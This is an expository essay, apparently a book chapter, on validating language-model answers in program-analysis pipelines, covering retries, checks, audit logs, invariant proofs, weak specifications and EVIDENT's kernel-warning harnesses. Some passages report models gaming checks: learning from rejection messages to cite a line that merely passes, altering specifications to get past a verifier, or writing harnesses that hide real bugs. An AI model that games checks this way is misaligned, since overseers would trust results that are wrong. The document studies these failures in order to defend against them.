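When a check rejects an answer, the pipeline can ask again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a retry with the same prompt and evidence contains no information about the failure. It may produce a different answer, but nothing makes that answer more likely to be right. The retry should therefore include the reason for the rejection, in enough detail to identify the mistake. If the model wrongly answered "no" about `readHeader`, the retry would include the path from `socket.readLine` to the return statement.

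Feedback from a strong checker can greatly improve a model's results. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove whether programs were equivalent, and a verifier checked each proof. Over 1,000 evaluations, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4 per cent without feedback to 79.7 per cent with it. One model, Opus, went from 54.5 to 97.5 per cent. The figures without feedback count only the first response, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Repairs were most common when the proof had the right form and conclusion but contained a faulty step, which the verifier could identify. The models repaired 125 of 159 such proofs.

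A weaker check often gives the model no useful feedback. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) notes that there is an error message only when the solver fails to run. If the model leaves out a constraint, the solver runs normally and the pipeline gets no sign of a problem. LLMDFA's solver scripts had the same weakness.

Models also tend to repeat themselves. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), a model proposes hints for a constraint solver. Although the prompt for each new round lists the hints that have already failed, about 60 to 65 per cent of the hints in later rounds had appeared before. Those repeats can still help because the solver may need several hints in combination. In a call with a single answer, a repeat that fails the same check is a good reason to stop early. Retries may not even correct the output's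 format. In a small test by Shapiro and colleagues, allowing retries raised the average number of calls in the three least reliable set-ups from 1 to between 1.6 and 2.2 but did not change the share of valid outputs.

A retry can also make things worse when the model is revising something larger than a label, such as a query or a test program. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) describes a system at the software company Digibee that generates programs for connecting business systems. The system sends each error back to the step that caused it, for at most five rounds, and stops earlier if the set of errors no longer shrinks. It tries each change on a copy of the last accepted version and keeps the change only if it doesn't worsen the validation errors, structural defects, data-flow problems or test result. The change must also add no new error to a step that it touched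 or to one that had none, and a correction has to reduce the number of errors or failing steps. For example, if a revision removes two errors from step 4 but creates one in step 7, the system rejects it and keeps the earlier version, even though the total number of errors fell.

The system sorts the validator's messages before any repair, because some of them flag correct code. During development, Chaves and colleagues found that acting on every message damaged steps that had been right. A wrongful rejection therefore does more harm with a retry than without one, since the feedback pushes the model away from a correct answer. The new system cost 49 per cent less per case than the company's previous one in October, and 74 per cent less in November, after both systems had changed. By November there was no clear difference in how often the two systems' programs worked. The study did not test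 the acceptance rule separately, so these results do not show how much it contributed.

### Why more attempts can mean more wrong answers

It might seem that a pipeline with a weak check could compensate by trying more often. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a formula that shows why it can't. Let ε be the probability that an attempt is wrong, pₐ the probability that the check accepts a wrong answer, and pᵣ the probability that it rejects a right one. If attempts are independent and the pipeline retries until something passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

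q = εpₐ / (εpₐ + (1 − ε)(1 − pᵣ)).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not make a passing answer more likely to be right.

Over many questions the outcome is worse, because the questions that need the most attempts tend to be the hard ones. Suppose a check accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, and the model has a 0.2 probability of error on each of 80 questions and 0.9 on each of another 20. After one attempt at each question, the check has accepted about 70 answers, of which about 10 are wrong. If the pipeline retries until every question has an accepted answer, it adds about 30 answers, of which about 11 are wrong, so about 21 of the 100 final answers are wrong.

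Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in code generation. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each of several small programming problems, took the first that passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. If a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computation is free. When wrong solutions were harmful enough, the best limit was zero. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact limits are out of date, but the argument applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers.

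The formula assumes independent attempts, but feedback makes later attempts depend on earlier ones, which can help or harm. A proof checker's message helps the model find a valid proof. In the `readHeader` call, the check on "yes" only requires a line that calls a listed function. If a line is rejected, the model can learn from the message what kind of line would pass, and may then name one that has no effect on the returned value.

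Adding a second check helps more than adding attempts. Zhao and colleagues show that each further check multiplies the odds of an accepted error by pₐ / (1 − pᵣ), which is one third in the example above. This holds only if the checks err independently, so running the same test twice doesn't help. Each added check also rejects some right answers, which leads to more calls or more defaults.

### Choosing the default

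If no answer passes, the pipeline needs a default, and the best one depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. For both a bug-report filter and a patch generator, the best default is to leave things as they were before the call. The filter should keep the warning, because an unnecessary review takes a few minutes, while a dismissed bug may reach users. The patch generator should withhold the patch, because the original code is still there and a bad patch may break something that worked.

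For a question about a library method, the analysis has no earlier state to fall back on, since it must treat the method as a source or not. Kishor and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every input taints every output. That assumption is sound for any method, and it doesn't always prevent a proof. In their main example, a function with complicated parsing code gets the worst-case summary, and the checker can still prove the required property.

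When there are thousands of methods, assuming the worst about each unresolved one can produce many false alarms. *Artemis* (2025), which looks for a type of web vulnerability in PHP programs, classified 7,406 library functions by hand and found only 44 sources and 40 sinks. GPT-4o labelled the same functions with 91.1 per cent precision and 97.6 per cent recall, which corresponds to about 82 correct labels, 8 wrong ones and 2 misses. A function picked at random from this set has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being a source. With no other information about the function, treating it as a source would be worthwhile only if missing a source were at least 167 times as bad as adding a false label. The functions that a model can't settle are probably more likely than average to be sources, which lowers that ratio. A team that wants to prove the absence of a flaw has to accept the false alarms anyway,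 but a team with two days to look for bugs may prefer to leave unresolved functions out and list them separately.

Either way, the output should show where the pipeline used a default. Otherwise a reader can't tell a method that the pipeline proved harmless from one on which every attempt failed. Microsoft's engineers removed the same confusion from their empty sections.

### What an auditor can re-run

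Shapiro and colleagues recommend logging the provider's response, the result of the schema test and the result of the content check as separate events. For the `readHeader` call, a useful entry would also hold the exact input, the library version, the model's name and settings, the rejected attempts, the flow analyser's version and time limit, and the final outcome. With that entry, an auditor can repeat almost everything without the model, because the schema test, the search for the named line and the flow analysis are ordinary programs. The auditor can also rerun any script that a model wrote earlier in the pipeline, provided that someone saved it, or change the stored answer from "no" to "yes" and rerun the later steps to see which warnings reappear.

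The model's answer may not be reproducible. In tests by Trooskens and colleagues, direct calls to a model at temperature zero gave the same result 95 per cent of the time, while code the model had written in advance did so 100 per cent of the time. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay by the security company Trail of Bits, adds that model updates change behaviour even at temperature zero. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside that provider can ask it the question again. The log then holds the only copy of the answer, and any estimate of how often the model gets such questions wrong has to come from tests run while it was available.

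Repeating a check confirms only what the check tested. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes verifying a computation from verifying a claim about the world. Anyone can check its system's proofs without the model's weights, prompts or random seeds, but each proof depends on stated assumptions, some of which are judgments by a model. For example, a proof might establish that evidence supports exactly 82.3 per cent of an answer, given the model's reading of each piece of evidence. The `readHeader` check similarly depends on the list of functions that read outside data. If a library receives client text through a message queue that is missing from the list, a wrong "no" will pass the flow analysis every time it runs. The proofs by Kishor and colleagues assume that the program has no data races and no unsafe memory operations. If the log records such assumptions,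 an auditor can at least question them.

### Explanations and evidence

Many systems also store the model's explanation of its answer, but an explanation can prove little. In a case Trail of Bits describes, a developer ran the company's plagiarism detector, Vendetect, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, wrote a detailed bug report and submitted an extensive rewrite. The engineer who had written the function found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's file system could not distinguish. The failing tests were evidence because their result depended on whether the program worked, whereas the explanation would have been just as plausible either way.

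A reference to a source is more useful than free text because code can confirm that the cited line or record exists, though this check does not show that it supports the conclusion. Shapiro and colleagues list, among failures that go unnoticed, a quotation that appears in the source but does not imply the answer. Microsoft's fourth pass produces links of this kind, with the model's confidence in them, and the company calls this pass the newest and least validated part of the system.

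There are good arguments that bounded calls make a system easier to audit, but these works do not measure the benefit. Trooskens and colleagues write that every decision in their design "traces to a specific line of code". In the insurance example, an auditor could trace a mistaken approval to the line that tests for a diabetes diagnosis, but the error would lie in the value the model extracted from the notes. The log entry in their sample code contains only the decision and a version number, so the auditor would need to find that value elsewhere. Their experiments cover cost, speed, repeatability and security, and none involves an auditor. Koomullil reports that in one trial the log was informative for every action the system blocked, but this does not show how well people used the log. A direct test would plant errors that pass the checks in a set of results, give one group of reviewers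 the full records and another only the final reports, and compare how many errors each group found and how long each took.

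## Choosing a check for each answer

The faulty version of `slot_ok` tests only whether `n` is below 16, so it also accepts negative numbers. If a model reports that every accepted `n` lies between 0 and 15, most of the checks that an engineer might attach to the answer can let the mistake through:

| Check | What acceptance proves | How the wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The answer is two integers, the lower one first | 0 and 15 are two integers |
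| Citation | The line that the model cites exists | The model cites `n < 16`, which is in the source |
| Sample tests | The range is right for the inputs that somebody chose | The tests try 0, 7, 15, 16 and 100 |
| Execution | The range was right throughout some runs of the whole program | No request in those runs carried a negative number |
| Solver proof | The range is right for every input, if the solver and the translation into formulas are correct | It cannot pass, because the solver finds n = −1 |

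For the execution check, the pipeline adds an assertion of the claimed range just after the call to `slot_ok` and runs the program on real or generated requests. This usually covers more inputs than hand-picked tests, but still a finite number.

The order in the table applies to claims about every input. A single run is enough to show that something can happen. For example, an engineer can find out whether `slot_ok` accepts −1 by calling it with −1. A pipeline can therefore confirm many bugs by running the code, but it needs a proof to rule one out.

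The table omits a second model's approval because by itself it proves nothing about the code, though it can help decide which answers a person should look at first. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, in which execution-based checks caught errors in formal specifications that model judges missed.

### A wrong answer that costs only time

In the safest arrangement, a wrong answer from the model can waste time but cannot make the result wrong. Loop invariants are the standard example. Suppose an analyser has to prove the assertion at the end of this program:

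```c
int x = 0, y = 0;
while (x < 10) {
    x = x + 1;
    y = y + 2;
}
assert(y == 20);
```

A tool could follow these ten passes one at a time, but that stops working when the limit is very large or arrives as input. An invariant, here called I, replaces the separate passes with a single statement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, give the three tests that I must pass:

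1. **Initiation:** I holds when the loop starts, here with x = 0 and y = 0.
2. **Preservation:** if I holds and x < 10, then I still holds after one more pass.
3. **Termination:** if I holds and x ≥ 10, then y = 20.

In general, let P be what is known before the loop, B the loop condition, S the loop body and Q the goal. The tests for a candidate invariant I are P ⇒ I, {I ∧ B} S {I}, and (I ∧ ¬B) ⇒ Q. The second means that if I and B hold before S runs, I holds afterwards. The third, called the termination test, shows that the goal holds if the loop stops, but doesn't show that the loop stops.

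Suppose the model first proposes y = x. This holds at the start, but one pass through the loop turns x = 0, y = 0 into x = 1, y = 2, so the proposal fails preservation. The solver returns those values, and the pipeline sends them back to the model.

The model then proposes y = 2x. Both sides are 0 at the start, and each pass adds 2 to both, so the statement passes the first two tests. It fails the third because x = 11, y = 22 satisfies y = 2x and x ≥ 10 but not y = 20. The real program never reaches x = 11, but the proposed invariant does not exclude it. The counterexample shows that the invariant also needs an upper limit on x.

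The third proposal is "y = 2x and x ≤ 10". It holds at the start. Since x is an integer, x < 10 means x is at most 9, so x is at most 10 after another pass. When the loop ends, x is at least 10 and at most 10, so it equals 10 and y equals 20. All three tests pass, which proves the assertion.

The tests can also reject a true statement. "x < 10 or y = 20" is true every time this program reaches the loop condition, but it fails preservation. The values x = 9, y = 0 satisfy it, and one pass turns them into x = 10, y = 2, which do not. The program never has x = 9 and y = 0 together, but the statement doesn't exclude that combination. A wrongful rejection like this only requires another attempt.

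An invariant that passes all three tests proves the goal, whatever its source, so no proposal can lead to a false proof. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a verifier for C programs, describes a similar loop in which the solver keeps the valid invariants for use in a larger proof and returns the others to the model.

Harder loops leave more for the model to decide, but the guarantee stays the same. Wang and colleagues' system, CLOVER, handles loops whose bodies contain branches, so that different passes change the variables in different ways. The model proposes a separate statement for each branch, and the code joins them with "or". When the solver finds a counterexample, CLOVER works out which branch it belongs to and asks the model to repair only that part. Sometimes a counterexample starts in one branch and ends in another. The right repair then depends on whether the program can reach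 the starting values, which CLOVER also asks the model to judge. If the model judges wrongly, it repairs the wrong branch, but the solver still tests the result.

With GPT-5.1, CLOVER solved 355 of 366 standard tasks but only 35 of 54 tasks with branching loops. On those 54, the best earlier system with a language model solved 29, and the best conventional tool solved 22. When the model had to rewrite the whole invariant after each counterexample, CLOVER solved only 27, partly because the rewrites damaged parts that had been correct.

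### Lemur's proof rules

*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) expresses this division of labour as a set of proof rules. Lemur gives each test to an existing program verifier, which takes a program, a property and an optional assumption, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Properties and assumptions are both conditions at a particular line of the program. An execution that violates an assumption stops at that line, so the verifier ignores everything the execution would have done next.

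Lemur keeps a list of goals, which at first contains only the property to prove. The rules determine what may happen next:

- **Propose:** if the verifier returns "unknown" for the current goal p, the model suggests a property q, which becomes an assumption.
- **Decide:** if the verifier proves p under the assumption q, then q becomes the next goal.
- **Repair:** if q is not enough to prove p, or the verifier shows that q is false, the model revises q.
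- **Backtrack:** if the verifier cannot prove q, Lemur may return to p and try another suggestion.
- **Success:** if the verifier proves the newest goal without any assumption, the original property holds, because each goal on the list implies the one before it.
- **Fail:** if the verifier finds a violation of the original property, the property is false, even if the verifier was using an assumption at the time. Assumptions only remove executions, so any violation that remains can also occur in the original program.

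In Wu and colleagues' example, an unsigned 32-bit integer x starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass through a loop, and the goal is to show that x is never 30. In a verification competition, 19 of 24 tools failed on a similar task. Suppose the model proposes that x is even. That is true but doesn't help, since 30 is even too. Under the repair rule, the model strengthens the proposal to "x is divisible by 4", which excludes 30. The verifier confirms that this implies the goal, then proves that x is always divisible by 4, and Lemur reports success.

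A false proposal shows why Lemur needs both steps. If the model proposes that x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, the assumption fails at once, because x starts at 0. Every execution stops before it reaches the goal's line, so the verifier finds no violation and proves the goal. But the decide rule also makes the proposal a goal, and the verifier refutes it.

A second success rule can use some false proposals. It applies if q has the same truth value every time a given execution reaches its line. The rule splits the proof into two cases, one where q holds and one where it does not. If the verifier can prove p in both cases, then p holds.

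Wu and colleagues proved that if Lemur reports success, the property holds, and if it reports failure, the property is false. Both theorems assume that the verifier's "true" and "false" answers are correct, but assume nothing about the model. The rules alone would let Lemur run forever, so the algorithm limits the number of proposals for each goal and requires each new goal to concern an earlier line than the previous goal. These limits ensure that it always stops, though it may return "unknown".

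In 2023, Lemur with GPT-4 proved 107 of 133 small single-loop programs, while the ESBMC verifier alone proved 68. The researchers also tested 47 harder competition programs, which they chose because ESBMC and another verifier, UAutomizer, had both failed on them within ten minutes. Lemur proved 25 of these and the two verifiers proved one each, but the selection made the verifiers' low scores inevitable. Lemur's successful proofs on the harder set took about seven proposals on average, and one of the small programs needed 90 proposals.

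### Simpler rules and stronger models

Newer models can work with a simpler procedure. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model for a single invariant at the start of one loop, then runs two verifier queries in parallel. One tests whether the invariant is true, and the other whether the goal follows from it. If both succeed, Quokka reports the goal as proved. If the goal fails even when the invariant is assumed, Quokka reports the goal as false. In every other case it reports "unknown". Its soundness theorem is the same as Lemur's.

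Before it calls the verifier, Quokka also rejects any proposed condition that modifies a variable. This check affects soundness, because inserting such a condition as an assumption would make the verifier analyse a different program. In C, for example, `x == 5` compares x with 5, while `x = 5` changes x to 5.

Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 competition programs. GPT-5.2 did best, producing invariants that the verifier confirmed for 710 programs. Most of the benefit was speed. With a 60-second limit, GPT-5.2 helped the verifier finish 21 programs that it could not finish alone, but with a 500-second limit it helped with only one more. On Lemur's set of hard programs, where UAutomizer alone solved none in ten minutes, Quokka solved 24 within 500 seconds. Lemur solved 20 with the same model and took almost four times as long per solved program.

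Proofs seldom timed out because the invariant was false. Of 50 timeouts that the researchers examined by hand, 7 involved a false invariant. In 19, the model had repeated the assertion, and in 4 more it nearly had. Another 9 invariants were true but trivial, and 5 were strong but too hard for the verifier. In the remaining 6, the invariant was correct but the program's assertion was false. In one of the trivial cases, the model proposed that two counters were equal. Both started at 0 and rose by 1 on each pass, but the program's assertion involved a sixth-degree polynomial, and the verifier couldn't confirm even this equality in time. A pipeline using this kind of check should therefore record timeouts separately from refutations, since a timeout is not evidence that the model was wrong.

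### A proof covers only the property it states

In all these systems, the goal is fixed before the model answers. If the model can influence the goal or the conditions under which the goal must hold, a correct proof may establish nothing useful.

An impossible precondition is the extreme case. Suppose a model describes the state before the earlier loop as "x = 0 and x = 1". The invariant "false", which never holds, then passes all three tests. The first passes because no starting state satisfies the precondition, and the other two pass because no state satisfies the invariant. The solver would confirm both y = 20 and y = 21. Such proofs are called vacuous. A pipeline can detect this one by asking the solver for a state that satisfies the precondition, or by trying to prove something known to be false.

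A precondition can also be satisfiable but leave out the cases that matter. If a model gives `store` the precondition 0 ≤ n ≤ 15, a verifier can prove the array write safe without analyzing `slot_ok`. But `n` comes from a network request, and nothing forces the sender to keep it in that range. The proof is useful only if the pipeline also proves that every caller satisfies the precondition.

A postcondition states what must be true when a function returns. A weak one causes the opposite problem, because the verifier can accept a wrong function. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0, the verifier accepts a function that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the right answer is 7.

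To see how much a verifier's acceptance meant, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the pipeline translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, or 99.1 per cent. Only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a definition in a specification. For programs without a postcondition, Dafny had proved properties such as that no array access was invalid, but not that the program returned the right result.

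The prompt probably explains much of this, because its worked example had no postcondition. The 1.9 per cent figure also understates the number of useful specifications, since a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Most of the programs still appeared correct, since 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Only 77.4 per cent passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, or about 22 per cent, failed it.

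In Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, every component must have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, which the model also writes. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11 per cent) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (15 per cent) on another. Some specifications may have missed part of the requirement, but a fault in the translation to Rust or in the tests would produce the same failures.

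A correct program can also have a specification that is too weak. A pipeline can detect this by turning the postcondition into a small program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition "at least 0" would accept the wrong output 0, which shows that it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues applied a group of checks, including this one and a test of the preconditions, to 1,316 programs from the second Rust set that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535, or 41 per cent, passed every check. Weak specifications matter for program analysis because later steps often rely on a function's specification instead of its code.

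Other work has found the same weakness. *AfterVibe* cites the VeriAct system as showing that specifications Dafny accepts are often wrong in meaning. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that allowed results below −1. The function passed verification, but the tests exposed the mistake. The paper's system also includes statements that should be impossible to prove, and treats a successful proof of one as an error.

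A model trying to get a program past a verifier may also alter a specification that somebody else wrote. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which tests models on a verifier for C, counts both failed proofs and changes to the meaning of preconditions, postconditions and source code. A pipeline can prevent such changes by keeping the original text and letting the model add only invariants and other intermediate steps. Where possible, ordinary code should write the goal. In the array example, code can derive the goal that `n` must lie between 0 and 15 from the declaration `int items[16]`.

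### Answers without an automatic validator

A model's claim about how a program behaves is harder to check than a program the model has written, which engineers can test. Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025), in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, argue that no general automatic method exists for validating such claims. If a validator could always tell whether the answer "this pointer is never null" was right, it could decide for every program whether a pointer can be null, which Rice's theorem rules out.

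The argument rules out a validator that works on every program, but a validator could still work on many. The argument also concerns answers given without supporting evidence. If the model supplies an invariant along with its "never null", a solver may be able to confirm the invariant, and for many kinds of arithmetic it can always decide the three tests. Kishor and colleagues used this approach to prove taint summaries for most of the methods they tried. The solver will still fail to find a proof for some true answers, and those need a default.

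Wei, Zhang and Urban avoid the problem by giving the model decisions that affect only the precision of an analysis. For example, a program might call a function that returns its argument unchanged, first with 1 and then with 2. If the analyser stores both arguments under one label, it concludes that either call may return 1 or 2. With separate labels it gets both results exactly, but separating everything can make the analysis too slow to finish. Their analyser, llmaam, uses a model to choose which details each label includes. An earlier theorem shows that the analysis is sound for any choice, as long as the labels come from a finite set, so a bad choice can cause false alarms or extra work but cannot make the analysis miss anything the program might do.

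Checking the form of the output is enough for this kind of call, because the model returns a few true-or-false values and a number, and every valid combination is safe. The same check was almost worthless for the range of `slot_ok`.

There is little evidence that models make these choices well. Wei, Zhang and Urban ran GPT-4o mini three times on each of four very small programs and counted the program states that the analysis considered possible. Fewer states mean a more precise analysis. On two programs, llmaam matched the best of six fixed strategies. On the third, it beat all six in two runs (133 and 153 states, against 203 for the best fixed strategy) but not in the other (272). On the fourth, it did somewhat worse than the best fixed strategy. Wei, Zhang and Urban also suggest using models for other decisions of the same kind, such as which variables a numerical analysis should track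 together.

### Grading evidence that nobody can prove

A more precise analysis does not help when the missing information is outside the code. Mitchell and Wang consider a program that receives a payment request, parses it with one external library, verifies its signature with another and then transfers the money. The analyst has no source code for either library and wants to know whether only signed and valid data can reach the transfer. The answer depends partly on documentation and security advisories.

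Their proposal, agentic interpretation, splits this question into seven claims and gives each claim one grade for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence. Each grade is absent, weak or strong, so a claim can be in any of nine states. These states form a lattice, an ordered structure with a rule for combining any two elements. Here the rule keeps the higher grade for each kind of evidence. If one search finds weak support for a claim and a later one finds strong evidence against it, the record shows both.

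Ordinary code keeps a list of claims to examine and calls the model on one part of the program at a time. In the example, the model first reads the parser's documentation and finds weak support for the claim that the parser is safe. It then finds that the payment function does no validation of its own and that the signature library may not cover everything the function uses. These two findings count as weak evidence against the claim that the parts are safe together.

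The change puts the parser back on the list with a narrower question. Since no later step would catch a malformed object, the model searches for that type of flaw in the exact version of the library and finds an advisory. The parser claim now has weak support and strong evidence against it. After further steps, the claim that the whole program is safe has strong evidence against it and none in its favour. Mitchell and Wang invented the libraries and the advisory, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

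The procedure provably stops if the number of claims is limited and every call to the model returns. Grades can only rise, and each can rise at most twice, so seven claims with two grades each allow at most 28 increases. The proof doesn't establish whether the final grades are right. Unlike in a conventional analysis of this kind, the order in which the code visits the parts of a program can affect the result, because the model's answer depends on what it has already seen.

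The grades also need to reflect where the evidence came from. Mitchell and Wang rank sources in five levels: the model's opinion alone, a record somebody can look up, a record that applies to the exact program and version, agreement between independent sources, and a check by a tool, a person or an inspection of the source code. A single label that combined the highest strength with the highest source level would be misleading. If the model strongly believed a claim and a tool found weak support for it, the label would be "strong, checked", although no check gave strong support. Their more detailed lattice therefore records the strongest evidence at each level of trust.

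With this record, a reviewer can find claims that rest only on the model's opinion or have strong evidence on both sides, and a late discovery can reopen an earlier question. But the model still assigns the grades, and Mitchell and Wang acknowledge that the framework can't compensate for a model that consistently misjudges evidence. They have not yet built or tested a system.

Because grades never fall, the rule also makes any wrongly high grade permanent. If each examination has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding strong support, and the examinations are independent, four of them have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one such mistake. Mitchell and Wang suggest allowing a limited number of downward corrections, which would still let the procedure stop. The top level of trust also needs care, because it accepts inspection of the source code without specifying who must inspect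 it. If the model does, a misreading of `slot_ok` could be recorded as checked evidence.

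## How one system filters kernel warnings without letting the model decide

In EVIDENT, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in October, a model writes an analysis harness, a small program that sets up the state in which a piece of code can run, and a sound analyser examines the code inside it. EVIDENT drops a warning only if the harness passes a set of checks and the analyser then rules out the error. The model does not judge whether a warning is real, because its explanation, however plausible, would not prove that the bug is absent.

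### An audio driver with a faulty guard

The main example comes from an Android audio driver that accepts a list of settings from other programs. The list begins with the number of entries. In simplified form, the driver does this:

```c
int put_config(struct control *c) {
    int shift = c->mixer->shift;        /* a setting used further down */
    if (c->value[0] > 16) return -1;    /* value[0] has 64 bits */
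    int count = c->value[0];            /* count has 32 bits */
    for (int j = 0; j < count; j++)
        config[j] = c->value[j + 1];    /* config has 16 places */
    ...
}
```

The guard rejects every number above 16, but an attacker can still make the loop write past the end of `config` by sending −(2³² − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. This number passes the guard because it is below 16. The conversion from 64 to 32 bits then keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which is the same as adding or subtracting 2³² until the number fits. Adding 2³² gives 17, so `count` becomes 17 and the last pass of the loop writes to `config[16]`, one place too far.

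A model could easily dismiss this bug by stating that the guard limits the count to 16 and that negative numbers skip the loop. Both statements are true for every number that fits in 32 bits, and a reviewer might well accept them. But the line doesn't show how many bits `value[0]` has. In the real driver, the value sits in a union inside a nested structure, so finding its width means looking up several definitions. Li and colleagues often saw models stop after one or two lookups and draw a conclusion from partial information.

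### From a warning to a harness

The analyser is Eva, part of the open-source Frama-C framework for C programs. As Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues (2025) explain in the manual, *The Eva plug-in*, it uses abstract interpretation to compute, for each variable, a set that includes every value the variable can take. If the set for a divisor contains zero, Eva warns about the division. The sets can also include values the variable never takes. In one of the manual's examples, a variable `z` always ends with the value 3, but Eva's set also contains 1, so Eva would warn about a later division by `z - 1`.

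If Eva starts at `put_config` and treats `value[0]` as any 64-bit number, it has to warn about the loop. The hard part is setting up that starting point. The kernel's sound framework, ALSA, calls the driver through a function pointer stored in one of its own objects, and a precise analysis of the whole kernel is impractical. Eva has a mode that starts at a chosen function and treats global variables as unknown, but in drivers it often gets stuck in large networks of linked objects before it reaches the relevant code. Somebody has to build just the objects that the function needs, and EVIDENT gives that job to the model:

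1. Code reads the original detector's report, which contains the source of the untrusted value, the line with the possible error, and the path between them. It then lists the functions at which a harness could start.
2. The model picks one. If it starts in ALSA, it must build the objects through which ALSA finds the driver. If it starts in the driver, it must build the arguments that ALSA would have supplied.
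3. The model looks up definitions and callers with a code-navigation tool, writes a plan and then writes the harness.
4. Code compiles the harness and runs the checks. Any errors go back to the model. If no version passes within a fixed number of attempts, EVIDENT marks the warning "unresolved" and keeps it.
5. Eva analyses the accepted harness, with a fast setting and a slower, more precise one available.

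A harness for the audio driver could look like this:

```c
int main(void) {
    struct mixer mixer;
    struct control control;
    control.mixer = &mixer;
    mixer.shift = abstract_value(mixer.shift);
    for (int i = 0; i < LENGTH(control.value); i++)
        control.value[i] = abstract_value(control.value[i]);
    put_config(&control);
}
```

The `abstract_value` line makes Eva treat a variable as if it could hold any value its C type allows. The model chooses where to put such lines but not the range. The compiler takes the type from the real definition, so `value[0]` gets its full 64-bit range even if the model treats it as 32-bit. Eva then finds that `count` can exceed 16, and EVIDENT keeps the warning.

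### A correct proof about the wrong program

When a model proposes a loop invariant, the solver tests it against the original program, so a bad proposal can't produce a false proof. Eva, by contrast, analyses the driver only in the states that the model's harness creates. Suppose the model ignores `abstract_value` and lets `value[0]` range over all 32-bit integers. The attacker's number is outside that range, and the guard works for every number inside it, so Eva correctly proves that no error can occur in the harness. The mistake is the same as in the written explanation, but now a proof appears to support it, and the pipeline would drop a real bug.

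Let R be the set of states in which the real kernel can call the function, and H the set of states that the harness creates. Eva proves that no state in H leads to the error. This proof justifies dismissing the warning only if H contains all of R. Working out R exactly would take the whole-kernel analysis that the harness was meant to avoid, so EVIDENT can only look for signs that H is missing states in R. Extra states in H are safe because they can cause false alarms but cannot hide a bug.

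People who write harnesses by hand face the same risk. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that copies `len` bytes into a fixed-size buffer, with a harness that assumes `len` is no larger than the buffer. Unless every caller guarantees this, the assumption hides the overflow the analysis should find. The researchers also put 89 known defects back into four embedded operating systems and tested their own harnesses on them. The harnesses caught 66, and another 8 when the analysis followed loops further. Ten escaped because the analyser ran out of memory, which leaves only five that a wrong assumption about the inputs might have hidden. However, the researchers followed a systematic method and spent an average of 87 minutes on each harness, so their results are weak evidence about harnesses that a model writes in a few attempts.

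### Three checks on the harness

**Input range.** EVIDENT scans the harness for assignments that restrict an untrusted value to a constant or a narrow range. This check rejects the 32-bit harness described above. It also rejects a harness that fills a whole structure with zeros, because the zeros constrain fields the model may never have analyzed. It allows assignments that only connect objects, such as `control.mixer = &mixer`.

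Other variables can still hide a bug. The line `if (g) x &= 0xff` reduces `x` to at most 255 whenever `g` is not zero. If the harness leaves `x` free but sets `g` to 1, Eva will only analyze values of `x` up to 255 after that line. The June version of the paper describes an additional audit, in which Frama-C works out which other variables can affect the result. The harness must leave those variables free unless trusted setup code fixes their values.

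**Sink reachability.** If the harness never reaches the reported line, Eva reports no error there, which could look like proof of safety. For example, if the model forgot to set `control.mixer`, the first line of `put_config` would read through an invalid pointer, and Eva would have no valid state left to carry into the loop. To catch this, EVIDENT puts a marker at the reported line and does a quick Eva run. If Eva doesn't reach the marker, EVIDENT normally rejects the harness.

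Some lines really are unreachable, though. In one driver, a build option was switched off, so a helper function always returned "false" and the code behind it could never run. EVIDENT accepts that a line is unreachable only if Eva reaches an earlier point on the same route and raises no alarm before the reported line. The marker shows that Eva reached the line, but not that the untrusted value got there.

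**Path reachability.** A harness might reach the right line with the wrong value. If the loop were in a separate function, the model could call that function directly with a small count of its own and skip the conversion from 64 to 32 bits. EVIDENT puts further markers along the path the detector reported, for example where the driver reads the value, converts it to 32 bits and sets the loop limit. Eva must reach the markers EVIDENT selected for the chosen starting point. Reaching them doesn't prove that the value travels from one marker to the next, or that the harness includes every value a real caller could send.

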